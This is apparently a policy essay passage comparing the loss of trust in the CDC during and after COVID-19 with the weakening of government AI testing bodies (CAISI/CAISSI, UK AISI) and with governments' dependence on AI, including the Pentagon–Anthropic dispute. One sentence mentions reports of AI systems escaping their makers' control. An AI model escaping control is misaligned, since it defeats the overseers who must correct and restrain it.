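Some of the backlash also became law. By 20 May 2022, 21 states had new laws limiting the power of governors or health officials to issue emergency health orders, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2022). The other common count, from a Kaiser Health News analysis summarised by Becker's Hospital Review, is at least 26 states. It seems to be higher mainly because it covers laws that weakened public health powers in general, including those that restricted vaccine requirements.

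The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) describes several kinds of law, including bans on mask requirements and transfers of authority from one set of officials to another. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023) reports that 191 of 1,531 bills on emergency health authority became law, including some that expanded that authority.

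There is a reasonable democratic argument for some of the limits. Many emergency laws seem to have been written for floods and storms, which end within weeks, and legislators wanted a say once governors had been renewing orders for a year. But the limits will also apply to the next disease, which could be deadlier than COVID-19, and they will stay in force until legislators repeal them, even if approval ratings recover.

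### Control of the CDC since 2025

In early 2025 the new Trump administration took much firmer control of the CDC's weekly report. According to CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal*, the administration held back three finished studies of bird flu for weeks while the virus was spreading among poultry and cattle. It also ordered research on the health risks of wildfires, days after Trump had criticised California's Democratic governor over fires there. The agency's scientists had planned nothing on wildfires and had to search for studies that would fit.

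On 8 August 2025 a gunman opened fire on the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta and killed a police officer. Investigators linked the shooting to misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. The attack came more than four years after most Americans could first get a vaccine, so hostility to an agency can turn violent long after the restrictions that provoked it have ended.

Later that month the White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after the Senate had confirmed her, saying she was not aligned with the president's agenda. CIDRAP's *New CDC director faces first major test before she even begins work* attributes the firing to her refusal to approve without question vaccine policies from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Four senior officials resigned within days, according to KFF Health News' *Senior CDC Officials Resign After Monarez’s Ouster, Citing Concerns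 Over Scientific Independence*. One of them, Debra Houry, said the department removed evidence from public view if it didn't fit the recommendations.

The disputes continued in March 2026, when the CDC blocked its weekly report from publishing a study that found the latest COVID-19 vaccine cut hospital admissions for the disease by 55 per cent. The acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, objected to the study's method, which compares vaccination rates between patients who test positive and those who test negative. All such methods have weaknesses, but the CDC had used this one for years to study flu vaccines. A medical journal published the study in June with the method unchanged, as ABC News' *What to know about COVID-19 study that was finally published* (2026) reports.

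The CDC went about 11 months without a permanent director before the Senate confirmed Erica Schwartz in August by 51 votes to 44 (CBS News' *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director*). Madad and Bhadelia (2026), in *The CDC director's job just got a lot more complicated*, describe an agency facing several outbreaks after deep staff cuts. Five days after the vote, Trump signed an order calling for children to receive fewer vaccines. A judge had already blocked a similar change that the CDC announced in January. The CDC's chief medical officer, Jennifer Shuford, announced her resignation in October after about six months in the job, saying she wanted more time with her family (ABC News' *CDC's chief medical officer resigns after being hired in April* (2026)).

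The United States lost its measles elimination status in November, according to *US Has Lost Measles Elimination Status, Global Health Authorities Say* (Maxmen, 2026). Countries lose this status when the disease spreads continuously for a year. The changes at the CDC may have contributed, but they can't be the only cause, because the share of American children vaccinated by the time they start school had already fallen from about 95 per cent before the pandemic to below 93 per cent by 2024.

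### Trust after the takeover

In February 2026 KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found public trust in the CDC at its lowest since the pandemic. The Harvard and de Beaumont polls show who changed their minds:

| Share who trust health recommendations | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the CDC, all adults | 77% | 50% |
| From the CDC, Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| From the CDC, independents | 77% | 47% |
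| From the CDC, Republicans | 63% | 67% |
| From their state health agency, all adults | 80% | 66% |
| From their local health agency, all adults | 82% | 70% |

Kennedy had promised to restore trust in the CDC. Republicans' trust rose by 4 points, while Democrats' fell by 58.

State health agencies are a rough comparison for the CDC because Kennedy didn't run them. Trust in their advice fell by 14 points, while trust in the CDC's fell by 27, which suggests that events at the CDC itself caused at least 13 points of its decline. The true figure is probably higher, since people angry with the federal government may have become more suspicious of all health agencies.

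Partisan views of the CDC have also reversed. In Gallup's 2024 survey, the share of people who rated the CDC well was 46 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, but by 2026 it was 12 points higher among Republicans. Gallup asked only about 600 people about the CDC in 2026, so each party's figure could be off by several points, but that is far too little to explain the swing. If this pattern lasts, the CDC may never be able to persuade Democrats and Republicans at the same time, whoever is president.

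### Errors, attacks and exhaustion

People often conflate three explanations for the CDC's troubles: the agency made mistakes, politicians attacked it, and the public was tired of the pandemic. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the polls.

The CDC made mistakes, and in August 2022 its director at the time, Rochelle Walensky, admitted that its performance had not reliably met expectations. But Democrats and Republicans had the same faulty tests and heard the same confusing advice, so if those mistakes had been the main reason the CDC's ratings fell, the ratings should have fallen in both parties.

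In 2024, 65 per cent of Democrats still rated the CDC well, while Republicans' ratings had barely recovered. Exhaustion also does not fit this pattern well, because it should have affected both parties, though perhaps not equally, and its effect should have faded once normal life returned. It better explains some of the officials' departures, and may help explain why legislators began limiting emergency powers in 2021, after a year of restrictions.

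Political attacks are the explanation that best fits the split between the parties. But their effect is hard to separate from that of the agencies' mistakes, because politicians can more easily discredit an agency that has recently been wrong. Republicans may also have judged the mistakes more harshly because they were already more likely to oppose the restrictions.

The second fall in trust is easier to explain. There were no lockdowns in 2025 to cause fatigue, and trust fell mostly among Democrats and independents after Kennedy became health secretary. This time, politicians controlled the agency rather than attacking it from outside.

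### Denmark

Danes also lived through closures and changing advice, but their health authorities kept the public's trust. Denmark's parliament passed its first emergency law unanimously in March 2020, so neither the left nor the right began the pandemic opposed to the restrictions. In April 2021 Denmark became the first country to stop using AstraZeneca's vaccine altogether, because of rare blood clots. Still, more than 80 per cent of people aged 12 and over were fully vaccinated by September.

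Michael Bang Petersen, a Danish political scientist who advised the government, ran regular surveys and found that trust in the health authorities stayed high. Trust in the government fell after November 2020, when ministers ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink to stop a mutated virus and then admitted they had no legal power to do so. Danes seem not to have held the politicians' mistake against the health experts.

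Denmark is small and had unusually high trust to begin with, so its methods may not produce the same result elsewhere. But its experience shows that a long crisis with changing expert advice doesn't have to ruin an agency's reputation.

An experiment suggests that candour may help health authorities gain trust. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen et al., 2021) tested different vaccine messages on more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to get vaccinated.

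### Where AI safety bodies differ

Government bodies that test AI, such as UK AISI and CAISI, can't close schools or businesses or give the public any other orders, so most people have no personal reason to resent them. This is the biggest difference from the pandemic, but it may protect them less than it seems to. The CDC didn't order most closures either, but it still took much of the blame when politicians based their orders on its advice. If ministers defended an unpopular AI rule by saying they were following the testers' findings, the testers could be blamed in the same way.

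Few people have heard of the government bodies that oversee frontier AI, so hardly anyone is likely to threaten them or defend them. The CDC entered the pandemic with good ratings from both parties and had room to lose some support. If an AI body became known to the public during a partisan fight, many people would probably form their first opinion of it from a party leader.

The findings of AI testing bodies also affect companies more than citizens. The CDC needs millions of people to believe it before its advice does much good, whereas an AI testing body mostly needs to convince a handful of developers and the ministers who oversee them. If half the public distrusted a report on a dangerous flaw, the company could still fix it. Public distrust would harm the testing body more slowly, mainly by making it easier for legislators to cut its budget and for companies to ignore it. The risk of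 being ignored is serious for CAISI because its agreements with companies are voluntary.

In one respect, an AI oversight body may be easier to silence than the CDC was. Outside researchers in ten states had helped write the blocked vaccine study, and a journal was willing to publish it. AI evaluators may have seen a model before its release under a confidentiality agreement. If a minister stopped them from publishing, only the government and the company might have the results.

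### What they share with the CDC

AI evaluators also have to give advice before the evidence is settled. A model that passes its tests may turn out to be dangerous two months later, after someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities. Evaluators would then have to withdraw a reassurance, much as the CDC did over masks. They could reduce the damage by publishing what they hadn't tested along with what they had, though Petersen's results suggest that they might lose some influence at first by doing so.

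Both kinds of agency also ask the public to trust experts whose work few people can check, and to accept restrictions before they see benefits. The second request may be harder to justify for AI. More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, and newspapers published daily death counts, yet many people still thought the restrictions were excessive. If an AI rule prevented a catastrophe, there would be no deaths to count, and critics could argue that the danger had never existed.

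### What would make the analogy close

An AI testing body would resemble public health agencies much more closely if its findings started to cost ordinary people money. Suppose the US government halted the training of more powerful models for a year because of a testing body's report, and construction stopped on data centres employing 200,000 people (both figures are invented). Those workers would lose their wages immediately, while any benefit would be invisible. Politicians from the affected districts would have a strong reason to attack the report and would look for errors in it.

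If the government recalled a model after a test, and millions of people relied on that model for work or companionship, the recall would restrict citizens as directly as mask rules did. Requiring people to prove their identity before using a powerful model would do the same.

Still, people might not tire of a pause as quickly as they did of lockdowns, because most could keep using the models they already had. A pause could also be popular, since lockdowns put people out of work, while a pause might protect more jobs from AI than it eliminated in construction. The workers who felt most threatened by AI might then defend the testing body, and attacks on it would come mainly from investors, AI companies and places that depended on data centres.

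In that case, approving a model could put the body in more danger than objecting to one. If testers found that a new model posed little catastrophic risk, and companies then used it to replace thousands of office workers, the public might blame the testers for letting it through. The finding could still be correct, because testing for catastrophic risk doesn't measure the effect on jobs, but many people who had lost work probably wouldn't accept that distinction.

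## Government AI safety bodies in 2025 and 2026

No AI testing body has faced public anger on that scale yet, but in 2026 the American one lost two directors, stopped publishing some of its findings and began reporting informally to the White House. If unrest had little to do with these changes, governments can weaken oversight even in fairly calm conditions, and there may be little oversight left for unrest to damage.

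### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new body as industry's main contact in the US government. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Lutnick also directed it to focus more on national security and foreign AI. A month later the administration's AI Action Plan recommended many tasks for CAISI, such as testing Chinese models, but the plan wasn't legally binding.

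The British government had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reports that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has kept testing for catastrophic risks since then, so a body that drops "safety" from its name hasn't necessarily stopped doing safety work.

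### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, who had previously worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days as CAISI's new director in April 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, and that people attributed this partly to the White House's hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from people familiar with the decision, in which the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

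Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by early November, according to ABC News. A vacancy isn't proof of neglect, though, since UK AISI got an interim director in September 2025 and still had one the following summer.

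### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
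2. A developer can ask whether a new model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides.
3. If it counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order can't be used to create compulsory licensing. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It only requires the agencies running the review to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director.

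Within about a week, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes the halt as lasting until the government had implemented the order. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to ask two of the president's advisers to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because outside researchers and companies used its findings.

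The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Later that month CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. NIST has since issued CAISI guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do particular tasks.

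ABC News' statement that CAISI has stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. The main loss seems to be public assessments of American models. Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026), citing press reports, also says that CAISI stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered the executive branch to use it. NIST had retitled its AI page by the end of September 2026, and CAISI became CAISSI around the same time. The center's official remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is still mainly voluntary agreements, standards and unclassified tests.

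On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump had met the heads of the largest American AI companies days earlier. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the task force's job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups. A body with that job can't replace a team that tests models.

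Eight days later The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' summary of the report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the White House link was informal.

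### Lost independence or more influence

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published safety findings while working closely with the prime minister's office. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute says it has "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. The New York Times reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing when the company announced it in April 2026, and that the institute released its findings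 six days later.

But the American move looks worse for independence because Cairncross, according to The Standing, was among the officials who ordered the June halt. He would now supervise some of the people whose work it kept from being released. There is also little sign of extra money yet. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the centre for the 2027 financial year, but IFP notes that it prepared this request before Mythos came out, and so well before the October plan.

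### Money, staff and legal powers

The American centre gets $10 million a year from Congress, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. It also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so it had about $15 million in 2026. Transformer uses the $15 million figure and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year, so the £360 million of government backing that The New York Times reports must cover several years.

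| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10m a year, plus a temporary loan | About $80–90m a year | €46.5m at its launch in 2024 |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | 100 or more | More than 125 |
| Power to compel companies | None | None | Can demand information, test models and impose fines |
| Publication | Chinese models and general guidance since June 2026 | Many test results, though it keeps some private | Mostly rules and guidance |

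Transformer's comparison of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) implies that CAISI has around 30 staff if AISI has about 100. CAISI may have somewhat more, because AISI counts more than 100 technical staff alone. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do all of its work under the AI Action Plan.

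The EU AI Office has less capacity to oversee frontier AI than its size suggests, because its staff also promote the use of AI and work on rules for less capable systems. But its legal powers are by far the strongest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

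It is too early to know how firmly the Commission will use these powers. The office isn't independent, because it is part of the Commission, whose leaders also want Europe's AI industry to grow. But the law makes the office harder to sideline quietly than CAISI. A US official can exclude CAISI from a decision by not inviting its staff to the meeting, whereas the AI Act would still require the Commission to supervise developers if the office were left out.

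### Whether unrest played any part

Unrest almost certainly didn't cause the centre's troubles. Officials, legislators and journalists have offered many explanations for them, none of which involves protest. Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, before most of the growth in opposition to data centres. Nobody has suggested a connection between Burns's removal and the attacks on Sam Altman's and Ron Gibson's homes, which happened in the same month.

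The comparison with Britain weakly supports the same conclusion. London has had much larger marches against AI than San Francisco or Washington, and Britain also had a very large anti-immigration rally in May 2026, yet UK AISI kept its funding and continued to publish.

Public anxiety may have influenced Trump's actions on AI in the autumn. After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, then created the Super Intelligence Force. These steps were a response to incidents and hostile opinion, not to disorder. AI got more of the president's attention, but CAISSI still had no permanent director a month later. Leicht's argument that more attention doesn't automatically improve oversight fits this case fairly well.

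### What weakened the American centre

Deregulation is the most obvious explanation, but it accounts for only part of the government's behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, connects the 2025 renaming and the voluntary order to a wider effort to loosen federal oversight, which helps explain why the centre has no power over companies. That effort doesn't explain why the administration asked for nearly three times the centre's yearly appropriation, or why the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline.

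National-security secrecy is a better explanation for the publication halt. Officials who worry about hacking gave the order within days of the plan for classified tests, and a detailed report on a model's abilities could help attackers. Publishing results on Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 reveals less, because anyone can download and test them for free. But secrecy doesn't easily explain why the centre would stop reporting on Chinese propaganda, which the AI Action Plan had specifically asked it to study. Nor does it easily explain why the Commerce Department removed web pages in May about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

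Industry pressure probably shaped the order's terms. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30. Pillsbury, a law firm, also says the White House reportedly edited the order in response to industry concerns. There is much less evidence that companies wanted a weaker testing centre, and OpenAI has publicly asked for the centre to receive more money and support. A technically competent body that cannot punish anyone may suit AI companies well, since it finds flaws for them and could make compulsory rules seem less necessary.

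The gap between public and private pay hurts both the American and British bodies, so it can't explain why they have fared so differently. UK AISI pays staff below senior level up to about $195,000. The ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington had almost exactly the same maximum in 2025, according to IFP, though the government can pay some senior scientists more. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of Washington's best technical talent, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. Low pay makes it harder for CAISI to grow, but it did not cause the government to remove a director it had just hired.

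Disputes within the administration explain the most. According to Transformer, the decision to take Mythos and Fable offline came from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results had little influence. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) similarly blames personality clashes with Anthropic and a government struggling to keep up with the technology. A White House official told The Information that CAISI's leaders were moved because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Internal disputes also explain Burns's removal, if hostility to Anthropic caused it.

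The Mythos episode showed a weakness in US state capacity. The government had enough power to stop a leading company from offering its best models, and used it within days, but its own experts had no reliable way to affect the decision. More money for CAISI wouldn't fix this unless officials had to consult it.

### How much more unrest could take away

If politics has already made a testing body less useful, later unrest can do less further damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a healthy American centre would get companies to fix six out of every ten serious flaws in new models, and that the decisions of 2025 and 2026 cut that to two. Unrest that halved the centre's remaining effect would then leave one more flaw in ten unfixed, compared with three more if the centre had still been healthy. Someone worried mainly about American oversight might therefore do more good now by protecting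 CAISI from ordinary politics than by trying to prevent riots.

The centre's staff matter more than its recent influence suggests, because a future government that wanted serious oversight could build on them. If unrest led to a hiring freeze or drove the remaining experts out, that government would have to start almost from nothing. A government facing protests over AI would also have a new motive to hide an alarming test result, and the events of June 2026 suggest that a few officials can stop publication just by ordering it. Writing the centre's duties into law would make it harder to suppress results, in a crisis as well as in calm times.

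Britain and the EU have more to lose. UK AISI has the money, staff and access to ministers that CAISSI lacks, but no more legal protection, so its position depends on ministers continuing to value it. It is also a better place to look for an effect of unrest, because a sudden fall in its budget or published output would be much easier to notice and explain. If CAISSI shrank during a wave of protests, researchers would struggle to tell whether the protests or the existing disputes were responsible.

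## Governments that need AI to manage a crisis

Social unrest could weaken oversight of AI by making a government less willing to restrain it, even if the government is still able to. If AI were helping the government run benefit offices, gather intelligence and keep the economy growing, strict limits on AI companies could make its other problems worse. The government might then fail to act on its AI testing body's findings, even if it had kept that body fully staffed.

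The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes an early version of this worry. It imagines slow governments handing one job after another to private companies. By the late 2030s in its scenario, the US government has little capacity of its own and mostly manages contracts. When engineers are ready to switch on a dangerously powerful model, nobody can stop them.

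Governments can depend on AI in three ways. Operational dependence means agencies need AI models to do their work. Economic dependence means growth, investment and share prices depend on AI. Informational dependence means officials learn what the models can do mainly from the companies that build them.

The argument has four steps:

1. A government in trouble comes to depend more on AI.
2. It can't end that dependence quickly.
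3. Its officials expect that restraining frontier AI would cost them something they need.
4. They therefore hold back from restraints that would have lowered catastrophic AI risk.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best evidence so far on how governments depend on AI in their operations. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude was the only AI model in use in the military's classified systems. US forces had used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

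Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could combine legally purchased records of people's movements and web browsing into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons.

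The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials thought both categories had large grey areas. One told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that the military couldn't negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking some.

Anthropic rejected the demand on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon had also threatened to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government some control over private production. Amodei pointed out that the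 two threats treated Claude as both dangerous and essential.

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude. In mid-March its chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products that US forces were using in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The data company Palantir also had to replace Claude in Maven, a system that helps the military sort intelligence. Pentagon official Emil Michael said about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because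 several systems relied on Claude (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026).

The courts have split on the two designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader law (Defense News (2026), *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree.

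The Pentagon cut Anthropic off even though it depended heavily on Claude, so dependence doesn't always stop a government from acting against an AI company. But the Pentagon acted because it wanted fewer limits on AI, and its need for the technology seems to have made it less tolerant of a company's own safeguards. The disputed limits concerned how the military used Claude, however, and the Pentagon's demand wouldn't have stopped government experts from testing the model for catastrophic risk.

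The rest of the government acted differently. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described Anthropic and Trump as "in tune" while the Pentagon still called the company a security risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

### Replacing lost staff

Several US civilian agencies turned to AI after the staff cuts of 2025. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost about a quarter of its workforce that year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI would help the IRS keep collecting taxes, and in November the agency began giving AI agents to some of its legal and appeals offices. The Social Security Administration, which planned to shrink from about 57,000 employees to 50,000, expanded an automated assistant on its main phone line. OpenAI and Anthropic encouraged this by offering agencies their products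 for $1 for the first year.

So far, governments don't seem to depend much on AI. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where officials could not build AI agents or connect the Pentagon's AI portal to their email. An agency that makes such limited use of AI could stop using it without much trouble.

Staff cuts can make dependence much harder to reverse. The Pentagon took months to replace one model with another, but an agency that has replaced its phone staff with a model would have to hire and train people before it could switch the model off. A staff shortage also gives an agency a reason to adopt AI before working out the rules. The digital rights group EFF told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that governments must not do this (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights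 from Government AI*).

The COVID-19 emergency brought Palantir into Britain's National Health Service, and the company stayed long after the emergency ended. In March 2020 the health service hired Palantir for £1 to help manage data on the disease. That December Palantir won a two-year contract worth about £23 million, and in 2023 a group it led won a seven-year contract worth £330 million. Palantir had to compete for the last contract, and its software wasn't a frontier AI model.

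### Defence against hackers

Unrest would be a bad time for a government to lose its cyber defences, and AI companies increasingly help to provide them. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It has since announced that it is extending this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

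Governments have limited control over programmes that give organisations early access to powerful AI models. Under Trump's June order, officials help choose which organisations get access, but only if the developer volunteers for the review. A government that wanted to punish a developer would have to consider whether the country's banks and power companies might lose that access.

AI may be less useful to governments in a crisis than it seems. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June 2026 and found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The Commerce Department took Mythos offline that month despite its value to defenders.

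### How much of the economy rests on AI

In September 2025 the economist Jason Furman calculated that, without investment in data centres and information technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). If AI really were the only thing keeping the economy growing, few politicians would dare to slow AI down.

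Furman's more recent estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), is much smaller. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to work out what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. But the United States imports most of the equipment, and money spent on imports doesn't add to American output. Furman assumes that 75 per cent of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 per cent of GDP. The boom in share prices roughly doubles the effect, because people spend more when their investments rise.

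| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, late 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and share prices, late 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if spending levels off | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if spending keeps growing | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

These estimates leave out any productivity gains, which Furman thinks have been small so far. Federal Reserve economists reached a similar conclusion in Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, and found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI investment in 2025 added much less to GDP growth than to demand.

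In Furman's model, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. This would hurt the economy but wouldn't cause a recession.

Furman stresses that this is only one model's result, and economic dependence could soon be much greater. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that AI investment will average about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than railway investment reached during the American railway boom. Five of the biggest technology companies are together projected to invest more in 2026 than their operations generate in cash, so more of the money now comes from lenders and outside investors. A crash that left lenders with large losses could turn into a financial crisis.

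Politicians may also pay more attention to share prices than to GDP. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched. A fall in their share prices would be on the news the same day, and millions of people would see it in their pension savings.

### Lindblom's argument

The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why governments hold back from harming businesses they need. In a market economy, companies decide how many people to hire and where to invest. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, but the government can't order companies to create jobs, so it has to keep conditions attractive to business.

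Lindblom developed the point in *The Market as Prison* (1982). If a new rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less and unemployment rises, which punishes the government for passing the rule. The punishment is automatic, since no company has to make a threat or even think about politics. Officials learn to avoid such rules in advance, which makes the effect hard to observe because the clearest evidence would be laws that nobody proposed.

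Business often loses political fights, though. American companies lost many in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the government created the EPA and a national workplace safety regulator. The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that business is strongest when people are worried about the economy's future. The sociologist Fred Block argued in 1977 that governments can defy business more easily in wars and deep depressions, when they care less about private investors' confidence.

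An AI shock could fit either view. If unemployment rose in a weak economy, voters might accept almost anything that promised growth. But if AI companies prospered while other workers lost their jobs, officials would find it harder to defend AI investment as a source of jobs. Lindblom's mechanism works because voters want what business provides, so it would weaken if AI stopped providing those benefits, though the government might still want the tax revenue.

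Furman's figures suggest that the automatic punishment for slowing AI would be fairly mild today, at least in the United States. But an official who remembers only the 0.1 per cent figure would expect a disaster and act accordingly.

The blacklisting of Anthropic is a weak test of Lindblom's argument, because rivals could take over the work it lost and total investment hardly had to change. A rule that stopped every company from training more powerful models would be a better test. The EU's proposed delay to parts of its AI Act fits his argument better, though the proposal did not delay the main duties for general-purpose models.

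### Learning about AI from the companies

Governments depend on AI companies for information even when there is no crisis. CAISI and UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and companies largely decide what to publish about their own tests. The European Commission, however, has the legal power to demand information from them.

Even the Pentagon struggled to find out what it had bought. In a memorandum on the supply chain decision, Michael cited "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch. The appeals court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon couldn't use an old one for ever. An army can inspect a tank and keep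 it for decades, but with AI it has to trust the supplier again every few months.

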